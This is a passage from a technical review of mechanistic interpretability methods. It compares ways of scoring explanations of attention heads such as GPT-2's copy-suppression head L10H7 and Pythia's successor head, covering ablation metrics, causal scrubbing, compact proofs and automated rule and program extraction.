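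### Why measures based on loss disagree

The two scores reported earlier for the head's effect on loss, 82% and 45%, come from the same formula, with changes in loss in place of KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues average the signed changes to get 82% and their absolute values to get 45%.

Two hypothetical positions are enough to reproduce both figures. Removing the head raises the loss at the first position, where the head was helping, and lowers it at the second, where the head was making the prediction worse.

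| | Change in loss, first position | Change in loss, second position | Average with signs | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | +0.300 | −0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| CSPA | +0.146 | −0.128 | 0.009 | 0.137 |
| Effect explained | 51% | 36% | 82% | 45% |

Copy suppression explains about half of the effect at one position and about a third at the other, yet the net score is 82% because the errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel. An explanation that was badly wrong everywhere could score 100% if its errors balanced. L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps, so errors on different completions could largely cancel. The net score is a fair measure of how much of the head's average benefit comes from copy suppression, but we can learn little from it about how well copy suppression predicts the head's effect on any particular completion.

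On the completions where the head changes the loss most, copy suppression accounts for 73.3% of the absolute change. This supports the view that the many completions where the head is of little use pull the overall figure down to 45%.

They also point out that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose the token that actually comes next has a probability of 0.0001, and an ablation raises it to 0.0002 while leaving the proportions among the other tokens unchanged. The loss falls by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. CSPA tends to lose effects like this because it keeps only strongly predicted sources, and the failure then shows up in the loss but not in the KL divergence. In their data, completions with a divergence near zero and a sizeable change in loss were more common than the reverse. In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues say they hadn't realised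 this at first, and recommend using more than one measure.

KL divergence is still a sensible main measure, because errors can't cancel between completions. But the 76.9% score covers only the changes that KL divergence captures, and the absolute loss figure is a useful warning about the changes it misses.

### What the 76.9% supports

McDougall and colleagues' central claim is that at least 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression. The head also suppresses related words, which suggests that the true share is higher, but other features of the test inflate the figure.

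One gap is that the ablation uses the head's real attention weights. It decides which sources may contribute, but the model still sets how much each one contributes. If L10H7 gives "love" 60% of its attention in one sentence and 5% in another, the ablation reproduces both weights without explaining either. In the paper's own tests, recovery fell to 25% of the effect when attention was computed from predicted tokens instead, or to 61% with fitted corrections for every token. Those tests left the head's output alone, so the drop is from 95.2%, not 76.9%.

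The formula also covers only the head's direct effect, but this matters less because most of the head's effect on loss is direct (0.0102, against 0.0016 for the indirect paths). If the two effects add up and copy suppression explains none of the indirect part, the 82% net figure falls to about 71% (0.82 × 0.0102 / 0.0118). The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since about half of the indirect effect passes through L11H10, which also suppresses copies.

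The comparison with other heads casts the most doubt on the 76.9% figure. McDougall and colleagues reasoned that a good measure of copy suppression should give low scores to heads that don't suppress. They applied the ablation to every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads also scored above 50%. A score of 50% is therefore no evidence of copy suppression, and the gap between L10H7's score and those of the other heads is more informative than its gap from zero.

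They ran this comparison with the negative parts alone and with the positive parts included. High scores are easier to understand in the second version, because a copying head writes along the unembedding of the token it attends to, as L10H7 does, but with the opposite sign. An ablation that keeps both signs will therefore preserve much of a copying head's output.

They reply that they were working on stricter tests, which project the query onto predicted tokens and would probably recover less for other heads. That may be true, but the same kind of test gave 25% and 61% for L10H7 itself. A stricter test would help only if the other heads' scores fell further than L10H7's, and the paper gives no figures for them.

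The 76.9% figure is good evidence that L10H7 mostly acts by lowering the scores of tokens the model already predicts. It doesn't measure how much of the head's computation someone could reproduce from the written explanation, because that would also require predicting the attention weights.

### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues describe an earlier, more general test that influenced how the study of L10H7 measured loss. They identify which parts of a model's computation could be swapped between inputs if a hypothesis were true, make all those swaps at once, and measure how much performance remains.

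The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The algorithm then works backwards from the output. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, it picks another input on which the corresponding step gives the same answer, and uses the part's value on that input. For the other parts, it uses values from random inputs. It repeats this back to the text, so one prediction can combine values from dozens of inputs.

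For L10H7, the hypothesis might be that the head's output depends only on which predicted token already appears in the text. If so, swapping its output on "All's fair in love and" with its output on a song lyric where the model also expects a second "love" should not change the predictions. The swap will change them if the head suppresses "love" strongly in the proverb and weakly in the song. Causal scrubbing would therefore test the strength of the suppression, whereas CSPA copies that strength from the model.

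Redwood Research prefers swapping over mean ablation because a swapped value is one the model actually produces. An average may be unlike any normal value, and it removes variation that later components may depend on.

The method gave sobering results even on small models. One was a transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, and the most detailed one scored 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more ways to fail. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the textbook explanation recovered only 35% of performance. It rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads match three tokens in a row, let their queries and values depend on more of the first layer's output, and treated three first-layer heads separately. (None of these percentages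 is comparable with 76.9%, which has a different zero point.)

A good score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and a hypothesis can score too well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour. Redwood Research's example is the negative name movers, one of which is L10H7. On sentences where copying the name is right, these heads only hurt performance. An explanation that leaves them out will overestimate how much the copying heads contribute and may wrongly appear complete.

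The basic algorithm also permits a swap only when two inputs agree exactly. This is a problem for L10H7 because a better hypothesis would probably include the prediction's confidence, which varies continuously. Redwood Research describes a generalised version that could allow approximate matches, but says it has unsolved conceptual problems.

The researchers suggest catching incomplete hypotheses by letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the result most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a related idea to the components it splits a model's weights into, searching for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose partial removal does the most damage.

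### What would count as a good score?

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, commented some months after its publication, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and regretted having thought otherwise. Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. An explanation that scored around 50% could be mostly right but lack minor details, or it could be too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. A commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well.

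The method is still in use, however. Barez and colleagues list it as one of two popular ways to check whether an explanation is causally correct. They also list newer scores and benchmarks that compare methods for finding the relevant parts of a model.

A percentage is hard to interpret, so one alternative is to ask what the explanation lets someone do, such as construct inputs that fool the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models, with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero, on Python code and looked for the parts responsible for simple tasks. They first ran the usual tests. Mean-ablating everything outside the chosen parts preserved performance on the task, and removing only those parts ruined it.

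They then used what they had learned to predict a failure. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. This average shrinks in a long list, so they expected the model to misjudge the nesting there. The model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An equivalent test for L10H7 would be to write new texts, predict where the head will wrongly suppress a word and by how much, and then check. The present explanation is good enough to predict where this will happen, but not by how much.

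### Proofs in place of averages

All these tests sample some inputs and report an average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the model on every input would prove its exact accuracy, but that proof would be enormous. Someone who understands the model should be able to write a much shorter one. The explanation is good if the proof is short and the bound is close to the real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found it.

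A proof has to make more pessimistic assumptions about the unexplained part of a model than an ablation does. In the earlier example, "love" has a logit of 10 and "war" 9.5, and L10H7 lowers "love" by 1.5, so "war" leads by 1. Suppose the unexplained part of the head's output usually shifts this lead by 0.1 but could shift it by as much as 2. An ablation that replaces that part with its average leaves "war" ahead. A proof must assume the worst shift that can't be ruled out, so it can't guarantee that "war" wins. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case assumption a pessimal ablation.

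They tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
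| Treat attention, output and the direct path separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes even less computation but guarantees a much lower accuracy. Part of its guarantee comes directly from understanding the model, because the proof uses the fact that some quantities hardly vary with one of the numbers. Without that step, the guarantee drops to 34.9% for the same amount of computation.

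Many of the short proofs treat the head's QK circuit as if it had a single direction, which represents the size of the number. These proofs tended to give better guarantees for models in which this explanation was more accurate.

Small errors were the main obstacle. The product of the embedding, query and key matrices is very close to a single direction. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real model the errors mostly do not build up, and there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

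A proof about L10H7 is therefore a long way off. Ten layers with MLPs and normalisation come before it, and about a fifth of its direct effect is unexplained even on average. The proofs for the number task also had to be written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such proofs automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. But even for a model with 33 million parameters, about a quarter of GPT-2 Small's size, the resulting guarantee is useless for the whole model, though it has some value for a single MLP layer.

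Other researchers prove narrower statements. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network on every input in a continuous region. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate the largest error that a sparse autoencoder can make when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. These limits hold for every mixture of the vectors they observed for such sentences, including many that no real text would produce.

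In GPT-2, the possible error grows in later layers, and they think it may become too large for meaningful interpretation. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to identify the rest of L10H7's query with the existing autoencoders. Retraining in layer 6 with a method that takes the worst case into account reduced the provable limit on the error by about 90% and left fewer features active. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest after a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

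## A head with several jobs: the successor head

L10H7 is easier to explain than most heads because a single rule covers most of its direct effect. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B is harder. It raises the logit of "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday", and of "4" when it attends to "3". Gould, Ong and colleagues named such heads successor heads in *Successor Heads* (2023) and worked out much of how this one increments. They also tested it on ordinary text, where succession accounted for less than half of the head's benefit to the model.

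### The succession score

The test for a successor head uses the same kind of output table as the test for copy suppression. For each token, Gould and colleagues check whether its successor gets a higher logit than the other members of its family. The succession score is the share of tokens that pass:

succession score = (tokens whose successor comes out on top) / (all tokens tested)

A head counts as a successor head if it scores above one half. The tokens come from eight families: numerals, number words ("one", "two"), ordinal words ("first", "second"), days, abbreviated days, months, abbreviated months, and letters. Successor heads exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

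The score depends only on what the head writes. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found that selecting heads by where they attend works less well, in tests on three other models of about a billion active parameters. A successor head should attend to the latest item in the sequence, so Xu looked for heads that attend to the final token of prompts listing days, months or numbers. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 7% of its attention on the final token and 91% on the token before it. Removing the top five candidates cut accuracy by 38 percentage points, while removing five random heads from the same layers cut it by 21 points on average, with a very wide spread.

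### How the input encodes order

A head could increment by memorising a separate rule for every token. A more economical way is for the input to encode "third", "March" and "3" partly alike, so that one rule serves them all. Gould and colleagues therefore tried to split each token's effective embedding into two parts:

e(March) ≈ index part for 3 + domain part for months

They learned linear maps that separate the two parts, so that the index part of "third" and the domain part of "January" should combine into something close to "March". Part of their evidence for a shared index comes from Roman numerals, which are not among the eight families. If the maps had only memorised pairs of familiar tokens, they would be unlikely to work on "IV".

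The head doesn't always follow this equation. It often fails to increment a recombined vector, even though it increments the original tokens. The split describes much of how the model represents order, but the head must also use information that the split loses.

A sparse autoencoder showed the index in more detail. Some of the autoencoder's features respond to a number's last digit. One, for example, is active on 5, 15, 25 and so on. Gould and colleagues call these mod-10 features, after the remainder when a number is divided by ten.

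Autoencoders can produce misleading features, so the researchers looked for the same structure in two other ways. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property directly from a vector. A probe for the last digit of numbers gave the right digit in 94 of 102 non-numeric cases, where guessing would be right about one time in ten. They also found single neurons in the first MLP that respond to numbers in this periodic way.

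The probe result is better evidence for a shared index than for a cycle of ten. There are only seven days, so "Wednesday" is number 3, and a probe could get it right whether or not the model treats 3 and 13 alike. Only the longer families, such as letters and months, have items past the tenth that could test this. The evidence for the cycle comes mainly from the numerals.

### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

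If the head increments by reading mod-10 features, changing those features should change its output. Gould and colleagues changed them in the vector for "fifth" by subtracting the feature for 5 and adding the feature for 7.

e(fifth) − f₅ + f₇ ≈ e(seventh)

In a simplified version, with invented strengths, the head turns each digit into the next one and leaves the family alone.

| Feature | "fifth" | After the edit |
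|---|---|---|
| Ordinal word | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit is 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Token the head should promote | sixth | eighth |

For edits to a higher digit, the head promoted the expected successor in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The strong result for numbers shows that the features influence the head's output, which a probe cannot show. The edit doesn't work reliably for days and letters. Since the unedited head can also increment months, days and letters, it presumably relies on other information for them.

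Edits to a lower digit run into another property of the head. Besides promoting the successor, it tends to favour larger numbers over smaller ones. Suppose that the edit leaves a trace of the original number in the vector, that this trace adds 4 to the logit of every larger number, and that the new digit adds 3 to its own successor. (These numbers are invented.)

| Edit | Logit of 24 | Logit of 28 | Expected | Result |
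|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 27 | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 28 | 28 |
| 27 to 23 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 28 |

The upward edit succeeds because the bias and the new digit favour the same number. In the downward edit they conflict, and the bias is stronger. This may not be exactly what happens in L12H0, but it shows why a correct account of the digits alone would mispredict some of the head's outputs.

The mod-10 features also don't encode the tens digit. They are the same for 25 and 35, so the head needs other information to promote 26 in one case and 36 in the other. It also has to treat 29 differently from 28, because both digits change from 29 to 30.

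### What the head does on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues next ran the model on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the public text collection Pythia was trained on. They sorted the predictions that L12H0 helped with into kinds and measured the importance of each kind in two ways. The first measure covers only the predictions where L12H0 did more than any other head to favor the correct token. The second divides the head's total reduction in loss among the kinds.

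| Type of prediction | Share of cases where L12H0 helps most | Share of the loss it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronyms | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying | Not listed separately | 11.7% |
| Other | 14% | 28.7% |

An acronym case might be a text that names the World Health Organization and then abbreviates it. In a greater-than case, such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17", the next two digits should be higher than 32.

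The two columns differ partly because the first gives every prediction equal weight and ignores those where another head helps more. Suppose L12H0 lowers the loss by 0.6 on a numbered list, by 0.3 on an acronym and by 0.3 on a copied word, but another head lowers the loss on the copied word by more. Succession and acronyms then each make up half of the first column, and copying is absent. In the second column, succession makes up 50% and the other two 25% each. The second measure is closer to what a complete account needs, because small contributions can add up.

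Succession is the largest category in both columns, so the name is reasonable. In a separate check, the head performed its incrementing role in all 64 numbered lists examined, but those lists alone would not have revealed its role in acronyms.

The 38.2% is also an upper limit on how much loss reduction through succession the mod-10 mechanism explains, because the mechanism covers days and letters poorly. The figure isn't directly comparable to the 76.9% for L10H7, which comes from an ablation rather than from sorting predictions by type.

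The number of jobs the head has depends on which behaviours are counted together. Greater-than predictions may be a by-product of the same machinery as succession, since the head is biased towards larger numbers. Counting them with succession raises its share to 62.3% in the first column and 48.7% in the second, so even on this generous count, more than half of the loss reduction comes from other behaviours. Acronyms are harder to count as succession, because incrementing "World" does not produce "W".

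### A head whose behaviour depends on context

The successor head's jobs differ mainly in what it writes. A head in a much smaller model changes where it attends. The model has four layers and no MLPs, and its training data included Python code. Researchers were studying how it completes docstrings, the notes inside a function that describe its arguments in order. L1H4 turned up in two places in their explanation:

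- In the function's definition, it attends from a comma to the argument just before it, like a slightly blurred previous-token head.
- In the docstring, it attends from the marker that introduces an argument to the name that followed an earlier marker, like an induction head.

Short test prompts confirmed that the current token affects which behaviour appears. The head attended to recent tokens at a comma, behaved like an induction head at the docstring marker, and attended to the first token at an ordinary word such as "lemon". The current token doesn't fully determine the behaviour, though, because a comma can also produce induction in code that gives arguments default values.

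A follow-up study classified about five million rows of the head's attention, from 5,000 samples of training text. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by resting, but many rows fitted none of the simple descriptions. Some of these showed another behaviour, in which the head attends from one line's indentation to that of an earlier, more deeply indented line.

To see whether the model relies on these behaviours, the researchers wrote prompts for three of them and, at the critical position, forced the head to attend only to the first token.

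| Behaviour | Correct top prediction, normal | Correct top prediction, attention redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Matching indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% | 80% |

In the last case, the average probability of the correct token still fell from 0.87 to 0.40. All three behaviours therefore matter, at least on prompts written to elicit them. This is stronger evidence than attention plots, though the study didn't explain how the weights produce the switch.

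### Newer cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers call a head that does several unrelated jobs polysemantic. The clearest recent example comes from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for examining heads on a wide range of text. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the same head also attends between the pieces of a year. The model splits 1776, for example, into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. The head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

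The three behaviours could all come from one operation, so Luger and colleagues compared the head's queries, keys and outputs across the cases. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. That makes polysemanticity likely, but the analysis might pick up differences that don't affect the attention scores. A more direct test, which nobody has yet done for the line-length head, would build three heads that each do one job and check that together they reproduce the original.

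The attention patterns and the feature breakdown both suggested that the successor head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each of these years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A narrow task can also make a head look more specialised than it is, as happened with another head from the same model. Earlier work had found that this head helps to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. On wider text, it seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant. Its activations form one continuous cloud, and features for different kinds of relevant content, which are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, lie close together after passing through the key weights. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single broad job, but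 they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

A third head has the problem most similar to L12H0's. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any other city. The weights fit this behaviour, since a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities and is almost unrelated to those of other cities. But many of the texts where the head is most active don't show the pattern clearly, and some aren't about places, so the 98% rate on purpose-built sentences is weak evidence of how much of the head's work the rule covers.

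### How one head can do several jobs

A head can do unrelated jobs and keep their outputs separable, because it writes to many directions. L12H0 could write successors along some directions and acronym letters along others, and later components could read them separately. An MLP neuron has only one output direction, so other neurons have to help distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues make this comparison and add that they don't know whether their line-length head works alone or shares its jobs with other heads.

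A single head is limited when it has to do two jobs on the same input at once. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) considers tasks such as finding the smallest and the largest of a set of numbers. A single head followed by a linear classifier can easily do either one. The paper proves that it can't support both unless its value vectors have many dimensions or it computes with high precision, and this requirement grows with the size of the problem. Intuitively, attention has to concentrate on the smallest number for one task and on the largest for the other. The result doesn't rule out heads like L12H0 or L1H4, which can do different jobs at different positions in a text.

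However, separate directions aren't always separate jobs. *Beyond Components* splits L9H6, one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 Small, into singular directions. One separates names from actions, with average activations of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went". Another responds strongly to names in general, and a third responds almost only to the first token in the text. The paper treats these as distinct functions, but the first two could equally be steps in the single job of copying a name. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't established what effect each direction has on the model's output.

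### How common are polysemantic heads?

Estimates of how many heads have several roles vary widely. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and concluded that at least 90% have several unrelated roles, which leaves at most 14 with a single role. One of the heads with several roles, L10H2, both copies whole numbers and completes shortened web links, and removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer. The overall estimate is rougher because someone has to judge whether a head's most prominent features belong together. A head that supports many topics could count as having one general context role or a dozen specialised ones.

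Elhelo and Geva get much lower figures. They use each head's weights to score it against 20 relations, which they sort into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Among the heads with at least one relation, they count those with relations from more than one category.

| Model | Heads with relations from several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
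| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

The share generally falls as models grow, which could mean that heads in larger models have narrower roles. But the share is the same in the 8B and 70B Llama models. The paper suggests that the 8B model's share may be low because of the two models' design, in which groups of heads use the same keys and values.

These percentages probably leave out many jobs, since the method would overlook the line-length head's work with line breaks and L1H4's switch between attention patterns. The method can also count too many jobs, as it probably does for L10H7. For any particular head, a sample of its effects on ordinary text, like the one for L12H0, is more reliable than either estimate.

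## Explanations written by machine: rules and programs for every head

L10H7 and L12H0 each took a separate research project to explain. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 704, so explaining every head requires a faster method. Two recent studies automate most of the work. Friedman and colleagues extract rules from pairs of features in GPT-2 Small. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) have a language model write Python programs that imitate attention patterns. Both methods cover whole models, but each tests only a narrow part of what a head does.

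### An earlier survey by hand

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by hand and estimated that at least 90% of them have several roles.

Before W_O acts, each head in a layer has an output of 64 numbers, so the twelve heads together have 768. Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on all 768 numbers. Every feature direction d therefore consists of twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice shows roughly how much of the feature that head writes:

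share of head k = |dₖ| / (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d₁₂|)

If one head's slice has length 0.6, four others have length 0.1 and the rest are zero, that head's share is 60%.

For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the largest share and asked whether they belonged together. All ten did in 14 heads, eight other heads had only one or two exceptions, and in four the features fell into two groups. Early layers mostly had features for single tokens and short phrases. The features became more abstract up to about layer 9 and more grammatical again in the last layer.

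| Head | What its top features have in common |
|---|---|
| L0H1 | The word "of" (top six features) |
| L7H9 | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
| L8H1 | Copying prepositions |
| L11H3 | Keeping track of context over long distances |

Such labels are only hypotheses, but some are well supported by experiments. The features of two induction heads in layer 5 suggested that L5H1 needs at least two matching tokens before it copies, while L5H5 needs only one. Kissane and colleagues took real examples with two matching tokens and replaced the earlier of the two with a random token. L5H1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

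Other labels are vaguer. The survey describes L1H5 as doing "succession or pairs related behavior", which omits that this head avoids its own token. The survey also does not explain the QK circuit.

L10H7 isn't among the six notable heads the survey lists for layer 10, although it is probably the best-explained head in the model. Kissane and colleagues suspect that their late-layer autoencoders miss the features of negative heads. When they replaced the output of a late layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model favoured the correct name on the IOI task more strongly. That would happen if the reconstruction lost the contribution of heads that make the correct name less likely. But the model's other predictions also changed a lot, so the reconstruction may simply have damaged the layer.

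### Rules from pairs of features

Friedman and colleagues replace most of the reading with a calculation. They train a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head's output and use the public GPT-2 autoencoders for the head's input. They then try to state when each output feature is active in terms of the input features.

Two scores computed from the weights connect input features to output features. Let u be the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect an output feature, fₖ the direction of an input feature at the source, and f_q the direction of an input feature at the destination.

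value score of k = uᵀ W_V fₖ

attention score of q and k = f_qᵀ W_QK fₖ

The value score measures how much the output feature rises when the head attends to a position where feature k is active. The attention score measures how strongly feature q at the destination makes the head attend to feature k at the source. If both scores are high, the output feature should be active whenever q is active at the destination and k is active earlier in the text. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule because other words may come between the two.

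One output feature of L0H0 has the rule "If … then". Its value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score between "then" and "If" is 0.132. The feature is active at the end of phrases such as "If you want to take the risk, then". Another feature of the same head is active in texts about cars and needs a longer list of rules, including "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

Friedman and colleagues avoid searching all 600 million or so pairs of input features. For each output feature, they start with the 100 source features that have the highest value scores. For each of these, they take the 100 destination features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.

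They rank these pairs in two ways. The simpler way multiplies the two scores. The other multiplies each pair's attention score by a dummy factor of 1 and calculates, on a small set of texts, how much the output feature would change if that factor changed slightly. With fewer rules, the second ranking catches more of the cases where the feature is active, but it also raises more false alarms.

### How well the rules fit

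The test covers 100 randomly chosen output features for each head. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues collect the texts that activate it most strongly and an equal number of random texts where it is inactive. They predict that the feature is active in a text if any pair on the list of rules matches. They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well.

This tests only whether a feature is on or off, not how strongly it is active. It also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in ordinary text, because half the test cases are positive. Suppose a list of rules matches 90% of the texts where a feature is active and 10% of the others. In the balanced test, 90% of its positive predictions are right. If the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary texts, about 8% of its positive predictions there are right.

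Random inactive texts are also easy to reject because few of them contain "If … then". The test therefore provides little evidence about texts that match the rule but leave the feature inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall (catching the positive cases) over precision (avoiding false alarms).

Each rule is easy to read, but a full description of a head could need about as many rules as the head has weights. If all 2,048 features of a head needed 100 rules each, the description would have about 205,000 rules, slightly more than the head's 197,000 weights. Many features may need fewer, and someone interested in one feature needs only that feature's list.

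The rules also become harder to read in later layers. Input features in the first layer correspond closely to tokens. By layer 10 they come from earlier heads and MLPs, so a rule for L10H7 would pair two features that themselves need an explanation. Friedman and colleagues suggest replacing these features with the rules of earlier layers, but this makes the list of rules longer, and the description is only approximate unless someone also explains the MLPs.

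### Absence rules and counting rules

A head's attention at each position adds up to one, so a word can switch a feature off by drawing attention away from the word that switches it on. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. For example, another feature of L0H0 is active at "com" after "://", as in many web addresses, but not if the text also contains "twitter".

| Source token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
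|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score for "twitter" is close to zero, so attending to it barely lowers the feature directly. Instead, "twitter" lowers the feature mostly by taking attention away from "://". In an invented example, "://" has an attention score of 3, the first position has a score of 0, and only "://" contributes to the feature. "://" then receives 95% of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a score of 4 reduces that share to 27%, which lowers the feature.

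Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly would hardly reveal this, because "twitter" doesn't appear in them. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would miss it too, as Luger and colleagues note about their own work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ask how often heads follow the logic "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which depends on competition between sources.

Friedman and colleagues give several figures for how common absence rules are, and these measure different things.

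| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over a quarter | Features in the first layer with an absence rule |
| Over a third | Features with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, apparently in the first layer |
| A majority | Features with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, with higher shares in later layers |
| 5% to 25% | Text examples matching a skip-gram rule that also contain the distractor |

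A distractor, such as the feature for "twitter", is an input feature with a higher attention score than the feature in the skip-gram rule and a negative value score. This condition is easy to meet with 24,576 features to choose from. If ten features have a higher attention score and the signs of their value scores are random, the chance that at least one value score is negative is 99.9%. The first three figures therefore show that distractors exist in the weights, but not that they often matter. The last figure is a better guide to real text.

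An intervention on first-layer features gives firmer evidence. Friedman and colleagues took texts that match a skip-gram rule and added one to four copies of a word that activates the distractor to the beginning. On average, the output feature became weaker as they added more copies.

The third kind of rule depends on how often a word occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a feature of L0H10 that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. Competition with the first position can produce this effect. If each "games" has the same attention score as the first position, one occurrence gets half the attention, two together get two thirds and three get three quarters. A feature with a threshold at 70% would then need three occurrences. They report only isolated examples, so it is unclear how common such rules are.

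### Programs that imitate attention

Hayes and colleagues describe the whole attention pattern of a head with one short program. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on randomly chosen texts and record where the head attends.
2. Give a language model a summary of these patterns and ask it for Python programs that reproduce them from the text alone.
3. Collect the programs for all heads in one library, score them on new texts, and assign to each head the program that fits it best.

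A program might put all of a token's attention on the token before it, or on the first token in the text. The final library has fewer than 1,000 programs and cost about $150 to produce.

The score is the overlap between two tables of attention weights, also called intersection over union. If A holds the head's weights and P the program's,

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs of positions

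Identical tables have an overlap of 100%. Here is a text of two tokens and a program that divides attention evenly among the positions it can read:

| Destination | Source | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | First token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token | Second token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token | First token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second token | Second token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
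| Total | | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The overlap is 1.7 / 2.3, or 74%. The first token can attend only to itself, so every program gets that row right. Without that row, the overlap would be 54%, though in a long text one row has little effect on the overlap.

Hayes and colleagues measured overlap on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

| Model | Heads | Mean overlap of the best program |
|---|---|---|
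| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% |

An appendix gives lower means for two of the models, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. Scores also vary widely, with a substantial fraction of heads below 40%. The programs did worst on BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words and reads text in both directions.

### Overlap and the first token

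A program can have a high overlap with a head and still miss everything interesting about it. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the heads the programs fit well attend mostly to the first token, the attention sink where heads put their attention when inactive. A program that always picks the first token will fit such a head very well.

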